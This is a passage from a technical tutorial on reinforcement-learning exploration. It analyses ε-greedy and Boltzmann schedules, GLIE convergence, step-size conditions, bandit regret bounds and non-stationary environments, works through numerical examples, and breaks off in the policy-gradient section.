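The proof must still show that the agent visits every state infinitely often. This step relies on Singh and colleagues' assumption that the MDP is "communicating", meaning that every state is reachable from every other. Because there are finitely many states, the agent must visit at least one of them infinitely often. Suppose it visited some states infinitely often and the rest only finitely often. Then some action in a state of the first group would lead to a state of the second group with positive probability. The agent would take that action infinitely often, and the transition probability is the same each time, so it would also reach the second state infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

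Without this assumption, GLIE guarantees much less. Suppose we add a third action that scraps the machine permanently. An agent with ε = c/n(s) is certain to scrap the machine eventually, because otherwise it would visit the sound or worn state infinitely often and take every action there. Its policy is still GLIE, since the definition only covers states that the agent visits infinitely often. But once the machine is scrapped, the agent's estimates for the sound and worn states never improve, however wrong they are.

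### Cooling a Boltzmann agent

For Boltzmann exploration, the corresponding question is how fast the temperature may fall, or how fast the inverse temperature β may rise. Let C(s) be the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values in state s. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula has m terms, none larger than the one for the best action, so every action has a probability of at least

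exp(−β C(s)) / m.

We want this to be at least 1/(m n(s)), because those probabilities have an infinite sum. This requires exp(−β C(s)) ≥ 1/n(s), or

β ≤ ln n(s) / C(s).

Singh and colleagues set β equal to this limit. If rewards are bounded, the estimates are too, so C(s) cannot grow indefinitely and β goes to infinity. The policy therefore becomes greedy in the limit. (If all the estimates in a state are equal, C(s) is zero and the formula breaks down, but then every temperature gives the same uniform choice.)

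Logarithmic cooling is very slow. If C(s) stays the same, the temperature at visit 1,000 takes until visit 1,000,000 to halve. But using twice the scheduled β at every visit would be too fast, since the worst action's probability would then fall roughly as 1/n(s)².

Dividing by C(s) also removes the Boltzmann rule's sensitivity to the size of the rewards. With the correct values for the machine, C is 2 in the worn state and 8 in the sound state. After 1,000 visits to each state, the temperatures are 0.29 and 1.16, and the agent takes the worse action with probability 1/1,001 in both states. If it used the worn state's temperature schedule in both, the probability of repairing a sound machine would fall roughly as 1/n(s)⁴, and the agent would soon stop repairing sound machines.

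### A chain of exploratory moves

Many implementations lower ε according to the total number of steps, t, rather than visit counts. Such a schedule can fail even if its values of ε sum to infinity.

Suppose states 0 to k form a chain. Moving right takes the agent to the next state, and moving left returns it to state 0. If the agent estimates that moving left is better in every state, it reaches state k only by making k exploratory moves to the right in a row. To keep the formulas short, we assume that every exploratory move is to the right. With ε = 1/t, the probability of k such moves in a row is of order t^(−k).

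For k = 1, these probabilities have an infinite sum and the agent keeps reaching the end of the chain. For k = 2 or more, the sum is finite and the visits eventually stop. After step 1,000, the expected number of further steps at the end of the chain is about 0.001 for k = 2 and 0.0000005 for k = 3. The agent still tries moving right from state 0 infinitely often.

*Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere, 2021) analyses a chain of this kind, adapted from a standard test problem called RiverSwim. The chain has two identical actions for moving left, each earning 0.01 in the first state. Moving right in the last state earns 0.02 on average. When γ is close to 1, the best policy is always to move right. However, an agent that has rarely seen the larger reward may underestimate it and spend its time comparing the two equally good left actions.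 If ε = t^(−α) with α above 1/k, there is a positive probability that the agent visits the last state only finitely often and never identifies the best policy.

The machine example also contains a short chain. If the agent's estimates favour running the machine in both states, the agent can repair a sound machine only by repairing a worn one and then repairing it again before it wears out. With ε = 1/t, this happens only finitely many times. Trying the action so rarely does little harm here, because repairing a sound machine is a mistake anyway.

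With ε = t^(−1/k), the probability of k exploratory moves in a row is of order 1/t, so the agent keeps reaching the far state. Overlapping runs of k moves are not independent, but we can divide time into separate blocks of k steps, and the sum of the probabilities over these blocks is still infinite. This schedule requires a great deal of exploration. The table uses it and assumes that half of all random draws are moves to the right.

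| Moves needed, k | ε at step 1,000,000 | Expected steps in the far state by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

After a million steps with k = 10, the agent still randomises on a quarter of its steps, and the chance that it has ever seen the far state is at most about 1 per cent. The guarantee of infinitely many visits is correct but of little use for a run this long.

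After reaching a state, the agent may also need one more exploratory action to try something new there. Al Marjani and colleagues allow for this in their general result. Let L be the largest number of steps on a shortest route between any two states. If ε decreases but never falls below t^(−1/(L+1)), the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. With S states, L is at most S − 1, so an agent that doesn't know L can use t^(−1/S). If the states are densely connected, L is much smaller and exploration can fade faster.

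Al Marjani and colleagues reduce the exponent further, to 1/(2(L + 1)), so that they can bound how long their algorithm takes to identify the best policy. With high probability, the number of times the agent has tried each pair then grows at least as fast as the fourth root of t, up to a constant.

These slow rates are unnecessary in an ergodic MDP, where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. Al Marjani and colleagues show that ε = t^(−ζ) is enough for any ζ below 1. Because the agent reaches every state without having to explore, trying an action there requires only one random draw, and the number of tries grows roughly as t^(1−ζ).

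Boltzmann exploration on a global clock has the same problem with chains. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) studies an agent that updates β once per episode. In the worst case, the agent has to pass through every non-terminal state before it can try a given action, so the bound on β becomes

β ≤ ln(episode number) / (2 × number of non-terminal states × B),

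where B is the largest size an estimate can have. With ten non-terminal states and B = 1, β can be no more than 0.69 after a million episodes. An action whose estimate is as far below the best as B allows then still has a quarter of the best action's probability, the same fraction as ε for k = 10 in the table.

Another way to avoid the problem is to randomise over whole episodes instead of single actions. In *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the agent occasionally picks a state-action pair at random and spends an episode trying to reach it. The probability of this in episode t is t raised to a power between −1 and 0. With an exponent of −1/2, the agent explores this way in about 2,000 of the first million episodes. An agent that knows the way along the chain then needs one random decision to reach the far end, instead of k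 in a row. It must first learn the way, which it does by planning with a reward for reaching the chosen pair.

### Per-state counts on the chain

With ε = 1/n(s), the agent never stops visiting the end of the chain, but the visits become extremely rare. The agent spends nearly all its time in state 0, so by step t it has made about

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/t ≈ ln t

moves from there to state 1. Each arrival in state 1 adds one to that state's count, so the number of arrivals in state 2 grows like the logarithm of ln t. At a million steps, ln t is about 14 and ln ln t about 2.6. Each further state adds another logarithm. For ln ln t to reach 10, t would have to be about 10^9,566.

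These figures are based on setting all constants to 1, and realistic constants make them smaller. With c = 0.5 and two actions, the agent visits state 1 three or four times on average in its first million steps, and state 2 less than once.

GLIE doesn't require such a fast decline. The schedule ε = 1/√n(s) also has an infinite sum and falls to zero. With constants again set to 1, the agent makes about 2,000 visits to state 1 in a million steps, about 90 to state 2 and about 19 to state 3. The global schedule ε = 1/√t also produces about 2,000 exploratory moves, but only about 14 visits to state 2, and visits to state 3 eventually stop. The per-state schedule works for a chain of any length, even if the agent doesn't know the length in advance. However, the agent loses far more reward with 2,000 exploratory moves than with the 14 or so it makes from state 0 under ε = 1/n(s).

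### Step sizes need their own counts

Trying an action infinitely often is not enough for the agent to learn its value. The step size α normally falls over time so that random noise averages out. The standard convergence proofs require the Robbins–Monro conditions, which state that, over all the updates to each state-action pair, the values of α must have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. If the sum of α is finite, the estimate may never get from its starting point to the correct value.

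In *Convergence of Batch Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation With Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2021) distinguish two ways of setting α. With a global clock, α depends on the total number of steps, as in α = 1/t. With a local clock, it depends on how many times the agent has updated that table entry, as in α = 1/n(s, a). They note that traditional versions of Q-learning use a global clock.

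A global clock can work if the agent keeps trying each action on a fixed share of all steps, because a fixed share of an infinite sum is still infinite. But if exploration fades, the share falls to zero. Suppose the agent takes an action with probability t^(−1/2) at step t and uses α = 1/t. The expected number of tries is infinite, but the expected total of the step sizes is the sum of

t^(−1/2) × 1/t = t^(−3/2),

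which is about 2.6 over all steps and only 0.2 after step 100. The same happens if the probability falls as any other power of t.

Suppose the action's true value is 1 and its estimate is still 0 at step 100, perhaps because the agent had not yet learned about the states it leads to. The agent tries the action about 2,000 more times by step 1,000,000, and infinitely often after that. Even if every try gives perfect evidence, the estimate rises to only about 0.18 on average. If another action is worth 0.6, the agent will almost certainly prefer it forever. The policy still satisfies GLIE, because it explores forever and becomes greedy with respect to its estimates, even though those estimates are wrong.

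Even when the agent tries an action on a fixed share of steps, a step size that follows a global clock needs careful tuning if that share is small. *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (2020) studies step sizes of the form h/(t + t₀). Its guarantee requires h to be at least 2/(σ(1 − γ)), where σ can be interpreted as the share of steps on which the agent updates a given entry. If σ is 0.001 and γ is 0.9, h must be at least 20,000. If the share falls to zero, no fixed h is large enough.

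An agent can try an action far more often in some situations than in others, even when exploration never fades. Tanimoto and Fukumizu (2024), in *State-Separated SARSA*, study problems where an action's reward depends on how long ago the agent last took it, up to some maximum. They calculate that with six actions and a maximum of six rounds, an agent choosing uniformly at random spends 6.7 per cent of rounds taking a given action at the maximum delay, but only 1.3 per cent taking it at a delay of five rounds. Their algorithm uses the same step size for every value estimate, so they replace random exploration with an initial phase in which the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often in its current situation. This evens out the updates, but after the phase ends, the agent may never retry an action it has underrated.

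With α = 1/n(s, a), the step sizes sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite for every pair the agent keeps trying, however rarely. Their squares sum to about 1.64, so the noise condition holds too. Local clocks also let Karandikar and Vidyasagar prove convergence with fewer technical assumptions.

The learning rate must depend on the number of visits to the state-action pair, not just to the state. Suppose an agent with m actions uses an exploration rate of ε = c/n(s) and a learning rate of α = 1/n(s). On the i-th visit to a state, it takes a given non-greedy action with probability c/(mi) and, if it does, updates that action's estimate with a learning rate of 1/i. The expected sum of the learning rates applied to that action is c/m times the sum of 1/i², which is finite. With c = 0.5 and two actions, it is about 0.41.

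Singh and colleagues list the step-size conditions separately in their theorem, but elsewhere they treat "every action infinitely often" and "step sizes with an infinite sum" as the same condition. The two are equivalent when the step size α is 1/n(s, a), but not when it is 1/t.

A global clock can work with fading exploration if α falls more slowly than 1/t. Suppose the agent takes an action with probability t^(−b) and uses α = t^(−a). The step sizes applied to that action have an infinite sum if a + b is at most 1, and their squares have a finite sum if 2a + b is more than 1. Both conditions hold for a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, for example. But if trying the action takes three random draws in a row, its probability falls as t^(−3b), and with a still at 0.7, ε can fall no faster than t^(−0.1). The designer therefore has to know how many exploratory moves the hardest action requires before choosing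 either schedule. With per-pair step sizes and per-state exploration counts, neither schedule depends on that number.

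## The reward lost to exploration

An agent whose exploration schedule satisfies GLIE can still lose a great deal of reward before its behaviour stabilises. Regret measures this loss as the expected reward the agent gives up, over a given number of steps, compared with always acting optimally. It is easiest to calculate in a multi-armed bandit, an MDP with only one state. The agent repeatedly picks one of K actions, or arms, and each arm's rewards come from its own fixed distribution. An arm's gap is how far its mean reward falls below the best arm's. The regret is the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the expected number of times the agent picks that arm.

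Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, another gives 1 with probability 0.45, and both otherwise give nothing. Each choice of the worse arm loses 0.1 in expected reward. With constant ε = 0.1, an agent draws at random on about 100,000 of a million steps. Half of those draws land on the worse arm, so the agent loses about 5,000 through exploration alone. Over ten million steps, it loses about 50,000. Regret grows in proportion to time because the agent keeps exploring at the same rate long after it has identified the better arm.

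Never exploring is worse. Suppose a greedy agent tries each arm once, and the better arm gives a reward of 0 while the worse one gives 1. The better arm's average stays at 0 and the other's stays above 0, so the agent never tries the better arm again. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives this as the classic failure of greedy choice. In our example it happens with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2, so the greedy agent loses at least 20,000 in reward on average over a million steps.

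### Matching exploration to the gap

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed the schedule

ε_t = min(1, cK/(d²t)),

where c is a constant and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the second best. The agent chooses at random for the first cK/d² steps and then explores less and less. If c is large enough, the probability of taking a worse arm at step t falls in proportion to 1/t, and regret grows only as ln t.

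The random draws add a logarithmic amount to the regret because the sum of 1/t grows logarithmically. The greedy choices add little because the agent has enough data by the time it relies on them. By step t, random draws alone have tried each arm about (c/d²) ln t times. The agent ranks two arms wrongly only if the average reward it has recorded for one of them is off by at least half the gap between them. With rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of this after N tries is at most exp(−N × gap²/2). Even if an arm has had only half of its expected random tries, this probability is at most t^(−c/4). With c = 6, the bound is t^(−1.5), which has a finite sum, so greedy mistakes add only a constant to the regret.

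In the example, c = 6 and d = 0.1 give ε = 1 for the first 1,200 steps and 1,200/t after that. The expected number of random draws in a million steps is

1,200 + 1,200 × ln(1,000,000/1,200) ≈ 9,270.

Half of the exploratory choices land on the worse arm, which loses about 460 in reward. Mistaken greedy choices add almost nothing to this loss, because by step 1,200 the agent has tried each arm about 600 times and the chance that it ranks them wrongly is about 0.0003.

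The table shows what random draws cost under this schedule and some others.

| ε at step t | Random draws in a million steps | Reward lost to them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| min(1, 4,800/t), from d = 0.05 | 30,400 | 1,520 |
| min(1, 1,200/t), from d = 0.1 | 9,270 | 460 |
| min(1, 48/t), from d = 0.5 | 525 | 26 |
| 1/t | 14 | 0.7 |

The losses in the last two rows look small only because the table leaves out greedy mistakes. With d = 0.5, the agent has tried each arm about 24 times when it starts to rely on its estimates, and has about a one in four chance of ranking the arms wrongly. To correct that mistake, it can expect only about 166 random tries of the neglected arm between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000. The bound on greedy mistakes weakens to t^(−0.06), and the sum of these terms is almost linear in time. With ε = 1/t, which satisfies GLIE, each arm gets about seven random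 tries in the whole run.

Setting d too low is safer but wasteful, since halving it here roughly triples the reward lost to exploration. The designer needs a good estimate of the gap, which is part of what the agent is trying to learn.

Auer and colleagues tested the schedule on seven problems with two or ten arms, for 100,000 steps each. They set d to the true gap and searched for the best c. When well tuned, ε-greedy almost always beat the other methods they tried, but no single value of c worked reasonably well on all the problems. Performance usually dropped quickly as c moved away from its best value, and when c was too small, regret grew linearly. Setting d too high has the same effect, because the schedule depends only on c/d².

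The same paper analyses UCB1, a rule that doesn't need to know the gap. UCB1 takes the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / number of tries).

UCB1 gives rarely tried arms a large bonus, so the agent returns to them without random draws. In the example, its regret over a million steps is guaranteed to be at most about 1,100. UCB1 also tries clearly bad arms less often than close contenders, whereas ε-greedy explores all arms equally. Auer and colleagues found that equal exploration hurt ε-greedy's performance on some of the ten-arm problems.

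Logarithmic growth is the best possible for an agent that has to do well on every problem of this kind. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that such an agent must eventually try each worse arm about (ln t)/D times, where D measures how easy it is to tell the arm's rewards from the best arm's. In the example, D is about 0.02, which gives about 690 tries in a million steps and a loss of about 69.

### Schedules that do not use the gap

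A designer who knows nothing about the gap can use a slower schedule. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses

ε_t = (K ln t / t)^(1/3)

and proves that regret is at most of order t^(2/3) × (K ln t)^(1/3) at every step t, whatever the gap. In the example, the agent makes about 43,600 random draws in a million steps and loses about 2,200 through them. This is less than half of what constant ε = 0.1 loses, but nearly five times the cost of the schedule with d = 0.1.

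The power 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the agent makes N random draws in T steps. It loses at most order N in reward on those draws. Estimates based on them are typically off by about 1/√N, and a greedy choice can lose that much at every step, or T/√N in total. The two losses are equal when N = T^(2/3). The hardest problems have a gap of about T^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million steps, which is small enough to be hard to detect but large enough to matter over the whole run.

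If the agent knows T in advance, it can use a constant ε of order T^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives the same T^(2/3) rate for such a rule. Constant ε therefore gives linear regret only if the designer keeps the same ε as T grows. The book also notes that more sophisticated methods achieve regret of order √(KT).

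If the exploration rate falls as t^(−b), with b below 1, random draws alone reduce the total reward over T steps by an amount of order T^(1−b). *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) proves a lower bound of this form for an ε-greedy agent that also learns from another algorithm's data. The extra data can improve the agent's estimates, but the agent still loses reward to the random draws that its schedule requires.

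Designers can have reasons to make an agent explore more than minimising regret would justify. *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making* (2020) studies ε-greedy agents whose designers also want reliable estimates of how rewards depend on the situation. Reducing exploration faster lowers regret but leaves less data on the actions the agent rejects, which makes the estimates worse.

### Boltzmann exploration

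A Boltzmann agent with correct estimates still takes the worse of two arms with probability 1/(1 + exp(β × gap)), where β is the inverse temperature. For this probability to fall as fast as 1/t, β has to grow like (ln t)/gap, or 10 ln t in the example. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi et al., 2017) proves that if β grows more slowly than this, regret grows faster than logarithmically.

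However, such a high β can make the agent abandon the better arm if it is used before the estimates are reliable. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider an arm that always pays 1/2 and a better arm that pays 1 or 0 at random. If the better arm pays 0 at first, the estimates differ by 1/2, and the agent retries it at each step with probability at most exp(−β/2). With β = c ln t, this bound is t^(−c/2). If c is above 2, these probabilities have a finite sum, so there is a positive chance that the agent never tries the better arm again and its regret grows linearly. The required rate corresponds to c = 1/gap, which is above 2 whenever the gap is below 1/2, so a schedule that rises at this rate from the first step fails on problems like this one.

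Singh and colleagues' logarithmic cooling avoids linear regret, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that its regret can still be of order T^(1−a) for any small positive a, which is barely better than linear.

The paper's summary says that every monotone schedule is suboptimal, but its proof is narrower, because one schedule for which it proves logarithmic regret also never decreases. That schedule holds β at 1 for the first 16eK(ln T)/gap² steps and then jumps to ln(t × gap²)/gap. It is important to wait for reliable estimates before cooling. In the example, the agent chooses almost uniformly for about 120,000 steps while it waits, and loses about 5,700 in reward, more than constant ε = 0.1 loses in the whole run. The designer also has to know the gap and T to set the schedule.

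Their repair is to give each arm its own temperature. An ordinary Boltzmann agent behaves as if it added random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each estimate and took the arm with the highest total. The noise has the same scale for every arm, however often the agent has tried it. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration instead takes the arm with the highest value of

average reward + (C/√n) × Gumbel noise,

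where n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm and C is a constant. After 4 tries the noise has scale C/2, and after 10,000 tries C/100. An arm with one unlucky result therefore keeps a good chance of another try, while noise hardly affects the estimate of an arm that the agent knows well. Regret is of order (ln T)²/gap for each worse arm, and at most of order √(KT) × ln K whatever the gaps. The agent needs to know neither the gaps nor T, only roughly how noisy the rewards are.

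Gupta, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Almost Boltzmann Exploration*, keep a single temperature but insert short phases in which the agent tries every arm equally often. Each Boltzmann phase is twice as long as the previous one. Regret is of order K(ln T)^(1+a), where a is a positive number that the designer chooses. When a is below 1, this grows more slowly than (ln T)², but the bound has an additional constant that can be enormous. It exceeds 2^4,000 when the gap is 0.1 and both a and the main exploration parameter are 1. In their experiments, though, very small amounts of pure exploration worked well.

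### Greedy rules over a fixed horizon

In recent work, Slivkins and colleagues study when a bandit agent can do without deliberate exploration because it partly knows how the arms' rewards are related. Suppose the agent knows that the two means in our example sum to 1. Once it has learned that the worse arm's mean reward is 0.45, it can work out that the other's is 0.55 without trying that arm again. Greedy choice then has logarithmic regret. Without such knowledge, the agent can't tell from the worse arm's rewards alone that the other arm is better, and it may choose the worse arm forever.

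They prove that this distinction is exact when the set of possible reward functions is finite. Greedy choice has sublinear regret, whatever data it starts with, if and only if learning the mean of any suboptimal arm is enough to show that the arm is suboptimal. Problems with this property are easy for almost any sensible algorithm. Most standard families of bandits lack it, although greedy choice can succeed when the agent's situations are varied enough and rewards depend linearly on the features of those situations.

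Linear regret is not always a serious problem in a short run. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study an agent that always takes the arm with the highest value of

(successes + a) / (tries + b).

With b = 0 and a large a, every arm starts with a very high score that falls as the agent tries it. The agent therefore tries each arm many times before abandoning it, and randomises only to break ties. A larger a loses more reward at first but makes the agent less likely to settle on the wrong arm. In our example, their approximations give an initial loss of a and a probability of 0.5 × exp(−0.81a) of settling on the worse arm. With a = 13, the total regret over a million steps is about 14, far below the 460 for ε-greedy with d = 0.1.

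The regret still grows linearly, but very slowly. The risk of settling on the wrong arm adds an average of 1.4 to the regret over the first million steps and about 1,400 over a billion. The choice of a also depends on the gap. With a gap of 0.01, the same a would leave about an 18 per cent chance of settling on the worse arm, which would add an average of about 1,800 to the regret over a million steps. Zhou and colleagues also give versions that need neither the gap nor the horizon, and report that their rules match or beat leading algorithms in simulations.

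Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, keep the random draws but calculate a schedule for each run. They consider a recommendation service that releases new items, updates its model perhaps once a day, and has a week or two before interest in the items fades. Their method starts from a prior over how much users will like each item, estimates the expected regret of a whole sequence of exploration rates, and improves the sequence by gradient descent. It can recalculate the sequence after each batch of data. They found that the best schedule depends heavily on how many users arrive in each batch. In these short runs, simple rules of thumb sometimes beat schedules derived from theory, and their method matched or beat the best rule of thumb in each setting.

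### Problems with many steps

In many-step problems, an agent can lose a lot of reward even if ε never decreases, because it may need a whole chain of exploratory moves to reach the reward. Suppose each episode lasts H steps and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent moves right every time. If its estimates favour moving left at every step, an ε-greedy agent succeeds with probability (ε/2)^H, which is about one in 10^13 when ε = 0.1 and H = 10. An agent that chooses uniformly at random succeeds about once in a thousand episodes when H = 10, but only about once in a million when H = 20. Until its first success, the agent misses a reward of 1 in every episode.

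Planned exploration is much faster. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) cites a bound for R-MAX, an algorithm that plans its way to actions it has not tried. In a deterministic problem, the number of steps R-MAX needs is at most the number of states times the number of actions times the episode length. For a chain of 20 moves, this is 840 steps, or 42 episodes.

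By comparison, an ε-greedy agent using the t^(−1/6) schedule, which keeps it reaching the end of a six-move chain, chooses its action at random about 120,000 times in the first million steps.

Yet ε-greedy works well in many practical problems. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, explain this with a quantity they call the myopic exploration gap. Take the agent's current greedy policy and any better policy π′. When the agent stores its values in a table, the gap is the largest possible value of

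(value of π′ − value of the greedy policy) / √c,

where c is at least 1 and large enough that neither policy visits any state-action pair, at any step of the episode, more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap is large if some much better policy mostly goes where the agent already explores. The number of episodes that the agent spends on policies with at least a given gap is at most of order

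H² × (complexity of the problem) / gap²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. For a table of values, complexity is roughly the number of state-action pairs. Dann and colleagues also prove a lower bound that nearly matches this.

On the ten-move chain with ε = 0.1, the only better policy moves right every time. The exploring agent does this with probability 0.05^10, so c is 20^10 and 1/gap² is about 10^13. If every move to the right pays 0.1, a policy that moves right just once is already better by 0.1. The agent does this in about 3 per cent of episodes, so 1/gap² is at most about 3,200. The agent can find a slightly better policy nearby and improve again from there, without having to find the best policy in one go. The analysis assumes that ε stays fixed during training, and Dann and colleagues leave decreasing ε to future work.

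Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a similar explanation in 155 deterministic problems, taken from Atari games, other video games and gridworlds. They calculated the Q-function of an agent that acts uniformly at random, and found that acting greedily on it was optimal in 104 of the problems. PPO, a widely used deep learning algorithm that explores by random sampling, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 problems, but in only 15 of the other 51.

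The chain shows that this property is not sufficient. Moving right is the better action even for an agent that will act randomly afterwards, because moving left removes any chance of the reward. But with 20 moves, a random agent that has moved right once still succeeds only once in about 500,000 episodes, so seeing the difference takes a huge number of trials. The effective horizon therefore also counts trials. If an agent with A actions tries every sequence of k moves and follows each with m random playouts, it needs A^k × m playouts for each decision. With A = 4, k = 2 and m = 16, this is 256, or 4^4, so the effective horizon is about 4 even if the game lasts 100 steps. Learning time is exponential in the effective horizon instead of the full length of the game. Laidlaw and colleagues found that bounds based on the effective horizon predicted the performance of PPO and DQN, another deep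 learning algorithm, better than earlier bounds did.

Simple noise is also enough in linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus a random disturbance, and costs are quadratic. The agent explores by adding noise to its control, and noise with variance v raises the cost of each step by an amount proportional to v. An estimation error of size e raises it by only about e², because the cost is flat near the optimum, and e² shrinks in inverse proportion to the total variance added so far. If the variance at step t is t^(−1/2), the total is about 2√t, so both increases are of order t^(−1/2) per step and √T over T steps. Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that fading noise achieves the best possible rate in this problem. The ε-greedy bandit agent has the worse rate of T^(2/3) because an estimation error of size e can reduce its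 reward by e rather than e².

### Environments that drift

These results all assume the environment stays the same. If rewards can change, the agent has to keep exploring. Explore-then-commit, for example, tries each arm a fixed number of times and then plays whichever did best forever. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows that a single change just after the trial phase can make this method lose at least (1 − 1/K)T in reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

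Even with constant exploration, an agent can adapt slowly to a change because its old data can outweigh its new data. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that, for every constant ε, an ε-greedy agent that averages all its past rewards can lose at least T/8 in reward with only one change. In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and a second gives 0 until about halfway through the run and 1 after that. The second arm's average reaches 1/2 only when the agent has received as many ones as zeros from it. If ε = 0.1 and the change comes at step 500,000 of a million, the agent has received about 25,000 zeros by then and needs as many ones, which takes roughly the rest of the run. With a higher ε, the agent collects ones faster, but it has also collected more zeros before the change.

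The agent therefore has to give old rewards less weight as well as explore. Suppose it uses a constant step size of 0.1 instead of averaging all past rewards. Starting from 0, the second arm's estimate passes 1/2 after seven rewards of 1. With constant ε = 0.1, seven random tries of that arm take about 140 steps. If the change comes at step 500,000, they take about 5,800 steps with ε = 1,200/t. With ε = 1/t, they take about 6 × 10^11 steps, because the exploration rate starts much lower and keeps falling.

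The best ε depends on how often the environment changes. Suppose the rewards change once every M steps, taking the wrong arm always costs g, and the agent needs n random tries to notice each change. With two arms, exploration costs εgM/2 between changes, and the delay costs 2ng/ε. The total is lowest at

ε = 2√(n/M).

With n = 7, the best rate is about 0.05 if the rewards change every 10,000 steps and 0.005 if they change every million. The rate may be very low, but it falls to zero only if changes keep getting rarer.

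Agents can also lose reward by forgetting old observations. Mendelson and Tadmor study a version of UCB that uses only up to a fixed number of the most recent observations. An agent with a short memory must keep relearning which arm is better, while one with a long memory reacts slowly to a change. They prove that the algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3) for every memory length, even if at most one change can occur. Another known algorithm, EXP3.S, has regret of about √T on the same problems, ignoring logarithmic factors.

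## Convergence results that assume a fixed policy

A learner's estimates can go out of date because the environment drifts or, even in a fixed environment, because the learner's own policy changes. Many convergence theorems avoid the second problem by assuming that a fixed policy collects the data. When the policy changes, some of these theorems hold unchanged, others need a new proof or give a weaker guarantee, and a few fail.

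### A Markov chain with changing rules

Under a fixed policy π, the agent's successive state-action pairs form a Markov chain. From (s, a), the next pair is (s′, a′) with probability

P(s′ | s, a) × π(a′ | s′).

When the policy π is fixed, the chain's transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the chain is time-homogeneous. If π changes from step to step, so do the probabilities, and the chain is time-inhomogeneous.

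Convergence proofs for a fixed policy use several properties of the homogeneous Markov chain. If the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, the chain has a single stationary distribution, and every pair has a positive long-run share of the steps. If the chain is also aperiodic, its distribution approaches the stationary one at a geometric rate, called the mixing rate.

Suppose an agent can stay at its current site or move to the only other one, and it estimates that staying is better at both. With ε-greedy, it moves with probability ε/2. For any constant ε above zero, it spends half its time at each site in the long run. If two copies of the agent start at different sites, the difference between their probabilities of being at the first site is multiplied by 1 − ε at each step. With ε = 0.2, this difference is below one in a billion after 99 steps.

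With ε = 1/(t+1) at step t, the difference is still 1/100 after 99 steps and shrinks only in inverse proportion to time. With ε = 1/(t+1)², the difference never falls below 1/2, so the effect of the starting state never disappears, although it would if we froze the agent's policy at any step. The share of steps on which the agent moves also falls to zero, so no positive minimum holds for the whole run.

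Every version of this agent's policy has the same stationary distribution. In the machine example, by contrast, one change in how the agent ranks its actions raises the share of time the machine is worn from a third to 82 per cent.

The table shows what happens to some standard results when the policy keeps changing.

| Result | What it needs | Under a changing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference evaluation | One policy to evaluate | Fails, unless the policy settles |
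| Policy gradient theorem | State frequencies of the current policy | Holds at each step, but not for old data |
| Q-learning in the limit | Infinitely many visits to each pair | Holds |
| SARSA in the limit | A policy that becomes greedy | Holds, with a new proof |
| Finite-sample bounds for Q-learning | A mixing rate and a minimum share for each pair | Weaker, with a new proof |

### Temporal-difference evaluation

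Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value function of a policy. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the simplest version updates

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ].

V converges to V^π if the policy is fixed, the agent keeps visiting every state, and the step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. The stationary distribution determines how often the agent updates each state. The update frequencies affect only the speed of convergence when the values are stored in a table, but they can also affect the limit when the agent uses function approximation.

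With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating, but their probability distribution still converges. Amortila, Precup and colleagues (2020) proved this in *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* for updates that cover every state in each round. Each round multiplies the distance to the limiting distribution by at most 1 − α + αγ, which is 0.95 for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. For TD, the mean of the limiting distribution is V^π. For Q-learning, the mean is above the optimal values because the maximum over noisy estimates tends to select ones that are too high.

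If the policy changes, V^π changes too. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.2 that ranks the machine's actions correctly has values of 14.6 in the sound state and 7.1 in the worn state. If one small update reverses its ranking in the worn state, the correct values drop to 13.8 and 4.5. If the ranking keeps switching, the estimates have no fixed value to converge to, so the theorem's conclusion no longer holds. If the policy settles, the estimates converge to the value of the final policy, but proving this requires showing that the effect of earlier changes vanishes.

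### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters of a smooth policy, such as a softmax, in the direction that increases its expected discounted reward J. The policy gradient theorem gives this direction as

∇J = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) Q^π(s, a), summing over all states s and actions a,

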